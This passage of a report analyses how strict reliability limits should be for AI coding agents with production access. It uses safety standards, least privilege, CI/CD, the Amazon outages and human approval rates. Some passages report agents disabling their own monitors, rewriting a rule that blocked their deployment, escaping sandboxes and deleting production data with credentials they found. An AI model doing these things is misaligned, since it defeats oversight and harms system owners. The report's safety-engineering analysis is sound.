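Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is 200 times stricter than the firm's:

500,000 hours a year × 1 in 1,000,000,000 = 0.0005 losses a year

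At that rate, the firm should expect one loss in 2,000 years. This would be excessive for most companies, because losing a database doesn't usually kill people, as a catastrophic aircraft failure does. The firm's existing limit is already close to the 1 in 10 million that aviation allows for hazardous failures, which could kill a few people. The FAA would accept the firm's limit as compliant, because the agency allows a factor of three at that level. The owners may not have realised how strict their limit was. A hospital whose agents can change patients' prescriptions might reasonably want an even stricter one.

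The firm would also have to divide its limit among the ways its agents could cause a loss, as aviation does. If there were ten, such as deleting a database, leaking a key or corrupting records, each would have a limit of 1 in 50 million per hour (2 × 10⁻⁸), which falls in level 3.

These figures count hours of agent work, added up across the fleet as an airline adds up flight hours. In calendar time, one loss in ten years is about 1 in 88,000 hours, which is too frequent even for level 1. A vendor who says an agent is "as reliable as level 2" should therefore say which hours it means. Strictly speaking, the claim makes no sense, because IEC 61508 assigns levels to safety functions and an agent isn't one. The firm can use the scale to see how demanding its limit is, but meeting a level's number would not make its agents compliant.

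### What the methods assume about software

According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, which dates from 2010, does not permit the use of AI. This is because both standards make a few assumptions about software, none of which hold for a language model.

The standards rely on a written specification of what the software should do. For a safety valve, that might be a single sentence specifying a pressure. Lundteigen observes that an AI system's specification is implicit in its training data and therefore much vaguer. Each user of a software agent also adds a new specification, which is usually incomplete. No test can establish that the agent carried out an incomplete instruction correctly in every case.

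Engineers also have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement. This lets them find unimplemented requirements and code that serves no requirement. A language model has billions of numerical parameters, and no engineer can identify the ones that implement "do not delete production data", or find and remove the ones that serve no requirement.

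Structural coverage checks that the tests have exercised all of the program. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from a company that sells requirements-management tools, names a demanding form of it, modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program deletes a disk only if the disk is a test copy and its owner has confirmed. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the confirmation is missing, and one in which the owner has confirmed but the disk is not a test copy.

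A language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and largely the same ones run for every input. Testers could therefore exercise nearly all of the program with a single prompt and still learn almost nothing about how the model would respond to the next one. They can try many prompts but have no comparable way to tell when they have tried enough kinds.

The last assumption is that engineers control every change and repeat the tests it affects. Pan and colleagues conclude that, for agents, the evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested. If the firm changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow, it has to record the change and retest the affected parts. Engineers can often identify those parts in ordinary software, but retraining a model can change any part of its behaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 broke sandboxes much less than Mythos 5, which shows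 that evidence about one version can be badly wrong about another, even when the change is an improvement.

An agent can still write safety-critical code under these standards. If engineers review and test the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, they don't have to trust the agent that wrote it. In aviation, developers have to qualify a software tool when it replaces part of the required work and nobody verifies its output. The difficulty is with agents that act on a live system, whose output takes effect before anyone can put it through months of checks.

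### Putting the safeguard outside the agent

Engineers at the chemical plant assume that the control system will sometimes let the pressure rise too far, and they assign the integrity level to the valve that responds. A firm could similarly let its agent do complicated and unpredictable work, and use a small conventional program to stop the few actions that could cause irreversible harm.

This makes the problem much easier, because the two failure rates multiply:

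losses per year = dangerous actions per year × probability that the safeguard fails to stop one

Lundteigen gives the example of a safety function that is needed once a year and fails once in 200 demands, which leads to one accident in 200 years. Now suppose that the example firm's agents attempt 100 actions a year that would each irreversibly destroy production data. That is 1 in 5,000 tasks, about a third of the rate at which GPT-6 Astra received level-3 flags in OpenAI's replay. To stay within 0.1 losses a year, the firm needs a safeguard that misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of these actions. Without one, it would need agents that are 1,000 times safer. (With 100 demands a year, the firm couldn't read the safeguard's integrity level off the per-demand column, but the multiplication still works.)

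The safeguard might be a rule in the storage system that refuses any request from an agent to delete production data. Engineers can specify such a rule completely, implement it in a few lines of code and write tests that cover every branch. The rule works the same way whatever the agent is trying to do, and replacing the model doesn't invalidate the tests.

The agent must not be able to change the safeguard. Agents at OpenAI have switched off their own monitors, and in the replay one rewrote the rule that was blocking its deployment. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call, request for credentials and outside message through a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. They suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted program. The agent's instructions can still include limits, but a separate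 safeguard must enforce them.

A person who approves each command is harder to include in the calculation. The FAA does not consider it currently feasible to assign probabilities to the errors of flight crews or maintenance staff. Instead, it asks manufacturers to verify that the crew would notice a warning and could reasonably be expected to respond in time. A firm should be equally wary of assuming that its engineers will stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands.

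### When no simple safeguard can tell good from bad

The valve works because a single measurement shows the danger. Some of an agent's dangerous actions are just as easy to recognise, such as a request to delete a disk labelled as production, provided the label is correct.

Other harmful actions look exactly like useful ones. If the firm's agents update customers' invoices, for example, a wrong total has the same format as a right one and goes into the same table. To tell them apart, a safeguard would need to determine what each customer owes, and a program that could do this in every case could have written the invoices itself. Similarly, a filter on messages to outsiders can detect something that looks like a password, but it can't reliably tell a harmless description of a bug from one that reveals a confidential plan.

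In these cases the reliability of the safeguard matters less than the share of dangerous actions it can recognise. If it recognises 90% of the 100 dangerous actions and never fails on those, the other ten still get through every year. That is 100 times the firm's limit, and building the same safeguard to a higher integrity level wouldn't help. The firm would need a safeguard that recognises at least 99.9% of the dangerous actions.

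Pan and colleagues propose adding a monitor that follows the whole task and looks for steps that are ordinary individually but don't fit what the user authorised. But such a monitor is likely to be another language model. It may catch many of these steps, but it has no complete specification or meaningful structural coverage either, so the firm could not claim an integrity level for it. If it runs on the same model as the agent, the two may also misunderstand a situation in the same way.

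Sometimes the firm can change the job so that a simple safeguard is enough. For example, the agent could write invoices to a draft table, and a conventional program could release only those whose totals match the customer's orders. Delaying deletions works on the same principle. If no such change is possible, the firm can keep its agents away from that whole category of work, which prevents useful actions as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, the firm has to rely on the agent's own behaviour, and these standards provide little help with that.

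### Adapting the standards to AI

Safety engineers have faced a similar problem before. Lundteigen writes that safety systems used simple electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many professionals doubted they could ever be suitable, because software was less transparent than wiring, its faults could stay hidden for years, it was easy to modify, and nobody had agreed on how to develop it safely. The industry worked on these objections, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. Critics now make much the same complaints about AI, so this precedent is some reason to expect progress. But engineers could read a controller's program line by line, which nobody can do with a language model.

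In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, which Lundteigen describes as identifying some ways forward. It covers AI used to develop safety functions, diagnose faults in them and carry them out, and the two bodies are developing it into a formal standard. Aviation organisations have also been drafting guidance on machine learning, mainly for models that stop learning before they enter service. A software agent often runs on a fixed model too, but its behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and stored notes, which may change every day.

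The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on how organisations manage AI. Pan and colleagues describe its risk management framework, whose four parts are assigning responsibility, mapping the context of use, measuring risks and managing them. In 2026 NIST also published a draft method for evaluating AI systems, in which testers state their objectives, build tests for the context, take measurements and question the evidence. Either document would help the example firm organise its work, but the firm could not use either to determine whether one loss in ten years is acceptable.

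Pan and colleagues make the most direct attempt to apply reliability engineering to agents. Before giving an agent more autonomy, the firm would write down its intended function, its operating conditions, what counts as failure and what evidence exists. It would then test the agent under stress, with reworded requests, failing tools and planted instructions. After deployment, the firm would treat each retraining or change of policy as a repair and check whether it lowered the failure rate. The firm would keep irreversible actions behind a safeguard until there was evidence from the field that the controls worked.

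The statistical part of this programme already works for some AI systems. California required companies testing driverless cars to report each time a car left autonomous mode, and published records also give the miles driven. Pan and colleagues analysed four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. The number of these events per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and about 14% for Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the decline could have been chance once the researchers allowed for how unevenly the events were spread. They recommend that a company in Waymo's position keep monitoring and not claim progress.

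Nobody has comparable public records for software agents. Most of the relevant experiments use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers planted. Pan and colleagues therefore think that controls such as restricted permissions and reversible actions are sound practice, but that their effect on failure rates in the field is still unknown. A firm that adopted their programme today would know more about its agents and would probably have fewer accidents, but it couldn't use the programme to show that it had reached 1 in 5,000,000.

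### Does high-reliability engineering carry over to more advanced AI?

AI safety researchers disagree about how much of this engineering will still apply as AI becomes more capable. Sceptics argue that it works for something like a spacecraft sensor because the engineers know exactly what the sensor should measure, how often, with how much error and in what surroundings. They say nobody could write such a description for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of beforehand.

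Supporters point out that developers already write long specifications of how their chatbots should behave, on topics from medical questions to requests for help with weapons, and expand them as the models improve. Supporters would also start with narrower goals, such as making a model's individual responses right 99.99% of the time on one kind of task. This approach wouldn't solve every problem that advanced AI might cause, but car engineering is worth having even though it doesn't solve every problem with cars.

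The sceptics reply that this resembles testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that is 99.99% reliable there may be very unreliable in cold rain. To trust it in rain without testing it there, engineers would have to understand the car well enough to predict how rain would affect it. Language models can be very reliable at a particular job in familiar conditions, but they sometimes behave strangely in unusual ones, and nobody understands them well enough to predict when.

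One compromise is to specify only what an AI must not do, such as break the law. That list is shorter, but the sceptics answer that nobody knows how to build a system that demonstrably follows even that rule. Another is to improve AI in small steps and fix each problem as it appears. This works well as long as we can recover from the mistakes. The sceptics worry that at some point an AI will have its first opportunity to do enormous and permanent damage, and that no safe test can fully reproduce that situation, however small the last step was.

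Even the sceptics regard deep understanding, careful testing and explicit requirements as the minimum for any system that has to work the first time, and they complain that AI companies fall far short of it. The two sides mostly disagree about whether engineers should start with the specifications they can write now or whether that would give false confidence.

The example firm can partly avoid this dispute by specifying some tasks exactly, such as renewing a security certificate, and by learning from failures it can repair. The sceptics' argument matters most when an agent moves from a test copy to the production system, where it may find passwords and data that were not in any test, and where its first serious mistake could be permanent. The firm therefore needs a safeguard in production that would work even if the agent behaved in a way no test had shown.

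## How does the bar change with access to production systems?

An agent that can only read files can't delete a database, so it doesn't need to meet the same limit as one that holds the production password. The table lists six kinds of access, roughly in order of danger.

| Access | Worst plausible outcome | What still stands between an error and harm | Standard that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
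| Read-only | The agent leaks a secret, or an engineer acts on its wrong advice | Limits on what it can read and where it can send data; the engineer's judgement | Harm limit for leaks, parity for advice |
| Writing in an isolated copy | The agent gets out of the copy through a link or a password it finds | The barriers around the copy | Parity for the work, assurance for the barriers |
| Proposing changes for review | A reviewer accepts a harmful change | Review, automated tests and the decision to merge | Parity |
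| Merging code | A security hole or a bug that corrupts data enters the next release | Automated tests and a separate decision to deploy | Parity, unless merging also deploys |
| Deploying | A faulty release corrupts every customer's records | Gradual release, monitoring and rollback | Harm limit, with an error budget for repairable failures |
| Administrator credentials for live systems | The agent destroys the data and its backups | Only what the credentials cannot reach, such as a copy at another site | Harm limit, with assurance that the safeguards work |

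Parity with engineers works best as a standard in the middle rows of the table, where failures are common enough to compare with the engineers' record and someone can usually repair them. It works badly for administrator credentials, because nobody knows how often engineers destroy production data. For those credentials, the owners have to choose a limit themselves, and they need evidence that whatever the agent can't access would still work after the agent's worst mistake.

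The order is only rough, because the data and the service matter too. An agent with read-only access to a hospital's records could do more lasting damage than one that can change a museum's opening-hours page. If an agent can read a secret and also open web pages, it can leak the secret by including it in a web address.

### A limit for the tasks that can reach production

Suppose that only 2% of the example firm's tasks, or 10,000 a year, can reach production. The owners still accept one irreversible loss in ten years, so the limit for those tasks is

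0.1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

This limit is 50 times looser than the limit of 1 in 5,000,000 for all tasks, although the owners accept no more loss than before. The calculation assumes that the other 490,000 tasks cannot reach production at all.

If the assumption holds, restricting access lets the firm rely on much weaker safeguards. At the rate of level-3 flags in OpenAI's replay, the firm would see roughly 310 flagged actions a year across all its tasks, but only about six in tasks that can reach production. If we pessimistically suppose that each of these actions would destroy data unless stopped, the safeguards could miss only 1 in 3,100 when every task has production access, but 1 in 63 when only 2% of tasks do. The real number in production tasks might be higher than six, because OpenAI's replay covered ordinary coding work, where agents may have had fewer opportunities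 to cause harm.

The looser limit also makes it easy to compare agents with engineers unfairly. The firm's engineers lost data once in 500,000 tasks, but that figure covers all their work. If 2% of their tasks also reached production, they lost data once in 10,000 production tasks. An agent that loses data once in 100,000 production tasks is then ten times safer than they are, although comparing it with the 500,000 figure would make it look five times worse.

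### Access that nobody granted

The firm decides which tasks get access to production, but an agent may find other ways in. The expected number of losses is really

losses per year = 10,000 × loss rate in production tasks + 490,000 × share of other tasks that reach production anyway × loss rate once there

Suppose that in 1 in 1,000 of the other tasks, an agent reaches production through a forgotten password, and that 1 in 1,000 of those tasks ends in an irreversible loss. Agents would then reach production this way in 490 tasks a year and cause 0.49 losses, nearly five times what the owners accept. That would be true even if the agents never made a mistake in the 10,000 tasks where the firm was watching for one.

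The loss rate in this example is 100 times the limit for production tasks. A rate that high is plausible because the firm's precautions may not apply to tasks it believes are harmless, and the agent may not detect that it has reached a live system. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found the token it used to delete the production database. If PocketOS had set its standard by the access it meant to grant, it would have judged that task by the second row of the table, even though the agent could do what the last row describes.

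At the same loss rate, the example firm could keep losses from unintended access below a tenth of its limit only if fewer than 1 in 49,000 of the other tasks reached production. Nobody seems to have published how often agents find working production credentials during ordinary tasks, so a firm has to investigate its own systems.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and practice, argues that the damage an agent can do depends on its effective capabilities, and that a warning in its instructions removes none of them. These capabilities include every password it can read, every service that accepts those passwords and every network route it can use. In the case of the 48,218 deleted files, the agent needed no password to reach live files from a test copy that was meant to be isolated, because some of the copy's folders were links to them. Even the builders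 of hacking tests can misjudge what an agent can reach, as the attack on Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated environment showed.

Much of the excess access comes from credentials that users hand over for convenience. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. If the user logs in with one common type of broad token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Someone who wanted help with one project may therefore have let the agent alter dozens.

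Security engineers try to avoid this by giving a program only the access its job requires, which is called the principle of least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why this is harder with agents. An agent is useful because it can choose how to do a task, so developers are tempted to give it a wide range of tools and passwords at the start. Agents also don't reliably choose the safer tool. In a 544-scenario experiment cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases when a weaker one would have been enough.

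A firm can restrict access in several ways at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes limits on which tools an agent can see, whether it can use a tool that the current step doesn't need, what the tool may act on, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent. For example, a firm could let an agent use a deletion tool only on the disk it created an hour ago. This works only if the agent has no other way to delete things, such as a powerful token that works outside the restricted tool.

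*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends basing an agent's permissions on its task. It also proposes that a separate service issue the agent a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent holds no long-lived secrets. If a password expires after five minutes, it is of little use to an agent that finds it in a file the next day.

Narrow permissions are hard to set correctly. Software would have to work out from a vague request what access the task needs, and an attacker who manipulates the request may obtain more access than the user intended. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent can't finish ordinary work, and an annoyed engineer may give it a broad token instead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore suggests judging such systems by how often they wrongly refuse requests and how much they burden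 users, as well as by how many attacks they prevent. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, some related defences are untested in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands.

A firm can test its assumption more directly by having an engineer search an agent's machine for passwords and tokens and check what each one gives access to. The firm can also block connections from agents' machines to production, so that an agent can't use a password it finds there. But cloud providers usually accept commands over the public internet, so the firm would have to block requests to the provider too.

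### How merged code and build files reach production

An agent can also affect production without connecting to it. Suppose an agent with no production password writes a script to remove abandoned accounts, but the script checks when each account was created instead of when the customer last logged in. The tests pass because every account in the test data is new. Two weeks later, the deployment system uses its own password to run the script on the live database and deletes the accounts of the firm's longest-standing customers. A log of the agent's tool calls would show only that it edited a file.

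Many software companies have automated the steps between merging a change and releasing it. *Continuous integration* builds and tests each change, and *continuous delivery* extends the automation to production. If a company's system deploys every merged change that passes the tests, an agent with permission to merge can in effect deploy as well.

This matters for the 2% calculation. The example firm's error budget assumed that each task produces one change. If all those changes go live automatically, all 500,000 tasks can reach production, and the limit goes back to 1 in 5,000,000. The firm could instead divide its limit equally between tasks with direct access and tasks that reach production only through code:

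0.05 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 200,000 tasks with direct access

0.05 ÷ 490,000 = 1 in 9,800,000 other tasks

The limit for the other tasks applies to losses, not to mistakes in the code. If review, tests and gradual release stop 99% of the changes that would irreversibly destroy data, agents can write one such change per 98,000 tasks and stay within the limit. The firm would have to verify the 99% figure, since the script in the example passed its tests.

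Build files need particular care because they specify which tests the automated system runs, when it deploys and where it finds passwords. An agent asked to fix a failing test could edit the build file so that the test no longer runs, which would weaken the protection for every later change. It could also add a command that prints the deployment password to a log. Some systems run a proposed build file before anyone has reviewed it, so an agent that can only suggest changes may already be able to run commands with production credentials. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends matching permissions to the task. For example, permission to fix a failing test should not include permission to change the build and deployment system.

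Agents seem to edit build and deployment settings fairly rarely. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made on GitHub. Agents changed files in YAML, a common format for settings, in 8,031 of them (24%), but many YAML files have nothing to do with building or deploying software. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that edits to build and deployment settings were uncommon. A firm could therefore require an engineer to approve every such edit without slowing its agents much. It would still need other protection against ordinary code that does harm once it is live.

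### How firms restrict their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best published evidence on what firms do. The researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six running a pilot. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial. The data come from April to November 2025, and the agents worked in 26 fields, including software, finance and healthcare.

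Several of the teams restricted their agents' access in ways that match the table. One used agents to investigate problems with live systems, but the agents could only read information and write reports for engineers. They worked through an interface that hid the details of production. Three teams let agents write in a sandbox and ran rule-based checks on the results before anything entered production. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it.

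Most teams also limited their agents' freedom. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in sandboxes with rigorous automated tests. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The example firm's agents, which make about 50 tool calls per task, have considerably more freedom.

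These figures describe people the researchers reached through conferences, online courses and professional networks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues present them as evidence of how practitioners think, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The figures are also at least a year old, and the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Since then, firms may have loosened their restrictions as agents improved, or tightened them after the accidents of 2026.

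The interviewed teams put correctness first and expected design choices such as read-only access to provide security. But read-only access doesn't stop an agent from leaking what it reads, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

Giving an agent the same permissions as its user is also only a partial solution. It stops a junior employee from using the agent to do something that only a senior employee may do. But many people have more access than any single task needs, and so does an agent with their permissions.

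### The outages at Amazon

Excess permissions played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system customers use. According to Reuters's account of that report, published in Hong Kong's The Standard, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that nobody intervened in the agent's work, and that Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

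Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It says that someone had misconfigured a role, or set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. According to the company, the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also calls the Financial Times's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false." Jacobs reports that employees said another AI tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage, and that Amazon said that incident affected no customer-facing service. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as an AWS outage.

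If the reports are right, the agent chose a drastic action and its permissions allowed it, and changing either would have prevented the outage. A firm setting a standard therefore doesn't have to decide which to blame. The example firm would count the outage as a severe failure because a mistaken action harmed a live system. But there is no sign that anyone permanently lost data, so the outage would count against the firm's error budget and not against its limit on irreversible losses.

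Amazon's shopping website then had a series of failures in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them.

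Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the scale of the damage to its own systems, which allowed an error by the engineering team to spread further than it should have. If this account is accurate, an AI tool contributed to an outage without changing anything itself. It would belong in the first row of the table, where the only protections are the judgement of the person taking the advice and any limits the firm places on that person.

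Amazon confirms that it introduced one new rule after the December outage, mandatory peer review for production access. It denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) also reported a plan for more senior sign-off, citing an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Roytburg cites CNBC's report of a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" when engineers deploy changes to the most critical parts of the store. This might mean a rule for AI-assisted changes or a rule for all changes.

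The confirmed rule depends on what a change can reach, while the disputed one depends on whether AI helped make it. The confirmed rule better suits a firm worried about production. A senior engineer who had to approve every AI-assisted change would spend much of the day on test pages and documentation, leaving less attention for the few changes that could bring down the store. The disputed rule would also become less useful as AI came to help with nearly every change. It would make more sense if agents' mistakes were unusually hard for an ordinary reviewer to spot.

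### Widening access one kind of action at a time

A firm that is satisfied with an agent's work in a test copy of its systems may want to give the agent more access. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, and not using evidence from one class to justify authority in another. For example, a thousand successful server restarts are little evidence that the agent can safely delete a database. Jarmak also keeps a minimum level of human approval, however good the agent's record becomes.

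This approach could make the example firm's limit easier to meet. Suppose that of its 10,000 production tasks a year, 9,900 are restarts and small changes to settings, and 100 alter or delete stored data. If the firm's permissions prevent the 9,900 from causing an irreversible loss, the entire allowance of 0.1 losses a year applies to the other 100, so the limit for those is one loss per 1,000 tasks. The firm could also leave those 100 tasks, about two a week, to its engineers and let the agents do the rest.

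## How does the bar change as people stop approving each action?

What an agent can access and how closely people supervise it are separate choices. The example firm could let its agents restart a server with an engineer approving each command, or at 3 a.m. with nobody watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's developers designed it to work without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision rather than a consequence of capability. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised therefore has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action.

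Rabanser and colleagues recommend holding an agent to a higher bar as it becomes more autonomous. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Someone who checks a coding assistant's output before it takes effect can catch its failures. How far the bar should rise depends on how many dangerous actions people stop when they have to approve each action, and in the largest published experiment they stopped very few.

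### Degrees of autonomy

Feng and colleagues name five levels of autonomy after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. It traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The last two columns apply the five levels to software work.

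| User's role | How the work is divided | Example in software | When a person can stop a dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs everything and calls on the agent for help | An engineer types the commands and accepts or ignores suggestions | Before each command |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent plan and work side by side | They split a repair job, and the engineer can take over any part | Whenever the engineer is watching that part |
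| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | The engineer approves a plan and comments on progress | Before the work starts and at each pause |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | The engineer hears only about exceptions | When the agent recognises that a command is consequential |
| 5. Observer | The user can watch and press an emergency stop | The engineer reads the log or reviews the finished work | Usually after the command has run |

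Coding tools that ask permission for each command don't fit neatly into one row. The agent plans and leads the work, as at the higher levels, but can't proceed without approval. This is nominally low autonomy, but it restrains the agent only if the person reads the prompts, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of having a user as approver. Level 4 also relies on the agent to recognise a consequential action, which the PocketOS agent failed to do.

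### How long agents run unattended

Most unattended stretches are short. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The agent typically worked for about a minute after a user's message before it stopped. In Claude Code, the median stretch was about 45 seconds in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

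The median Copilot session had 13 tool calls, but one in ten had more than 111, and the average was about 44. The average session lasted 63 minutes, including time when the agent was waiting for the user. The example firm's one-hour tasks of 50 calls are therefore close to the average session but much bigger than the median session.

The longest runs have been getting longer. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, though the figure then fell somewhat. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which an agent worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption. People also hand over larger jobs. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled Codex users had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours.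 A model estimated those hours, and the sample included only users who had allowed training on their queries.

Users also approve fewer actions as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in. This can stop an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little help against a single command like the one that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

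Software makers are now building this change into their products. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. The check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made it the default on every plan. Under this default, nobody approves individual actions unless the user or the user's employer asks for it.

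### How risk grows with the length of a run

Suppose that each tool call has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and that calls are independent. The probability that a run of *n* calls includes at least one dangerous call is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Length of run | Chance of at least one dangerous call |
|---|---|
| 13 calls (median Copilot session) | 0.13% |
| 50 calls (one of the example firm's tasks) | 0.5% |
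| 111 calls | 1.1% |
| 1,000 calls | 9.5% |
| 10,000 calls | 63% |

For short runs the chance is close to *n* × *p*, so a firm estimating its yearly risk should use the mean length of its runs. Using the median would underestimate the risk more than threefold if the firm's sessions resembled Copilot's.

Longer runs don't by themselves make a given amount of work more dangerous. The example firm's agents make 25 million tool calls a year. If 1 in 10,000 calls is dangerous, that is about 2,500 dangerous calls a year, whether the firm divides the work into 500,000 runs of 50 calls or 25,000 runs of 1,000. But with the longer runs, an engineer who checks the results after each run has a twentieth as many chances to notice a problem.

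The permitted rate per task also depends on how long the tasks are. With 25,000 long tasks a year, the firm's limit is 1 irreversible loss in 250,000 tasks. This rate is 20 times higher than 1 in 5,000,000 but allows the same 0.1 irreversible losses a year.

The formula can also be wrong in either direction, because calls in the same run are not independent. Dangerous calls probably cluster in runs where something has already gone wrong. Liu and colleagues found that tools failed in 9% of turns and that failures set off loops of retries, and in OpenAI's tests agents often looked for a way around an access error. Suppose that 1% of runs account for all the dangerous calls, at a rate of 1 in 100 within those runs. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but only about 1% of 1,000-call runs include a dangerous call, instead of the 9.5% the formula gives, and each of those runs has about ten.

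Risk can also rise during a run. If an agent wrongly concludes on its tenth call that a live database is a test copy, it makes every later call under that false assumption. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound when no user intervenes. If the probability of a dangerous call rose steadily from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 calls, the agent would have a 42% chance of making at least one.

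Some agents fail consistently on particular tasks, while others with the same average failure rate fail unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the consistent kind, because a firm can identify the tasks such an agent fails and keep it away from them. That isn't possible with an agent that fails at random, which is the case the formula describes.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

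In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment so far on whether people notice dangerous commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

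The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on the overall rate is about two percentage points.

People outside the experiment seem to approve prompts just as readily. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so even careful people would probably approve most prompts. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that never asks for permission.

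Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. In the 290 reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues collected, weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the command, for example because it named a script without showing what the script does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and edited files come with much more information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as trust, because it may only reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline.

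People did much better in an independent experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

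The higher figure is unsurprising, because each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, and the session lasted about 11 minutes, which left little time to get bored. But only 12% of these participants stopped the assistant from phoning the airport, while 79% stopped it from announcing publicly that they were travelling. Some may have let it buy the $12 travel insurance because they wanted it, which would hardly be a mistake.

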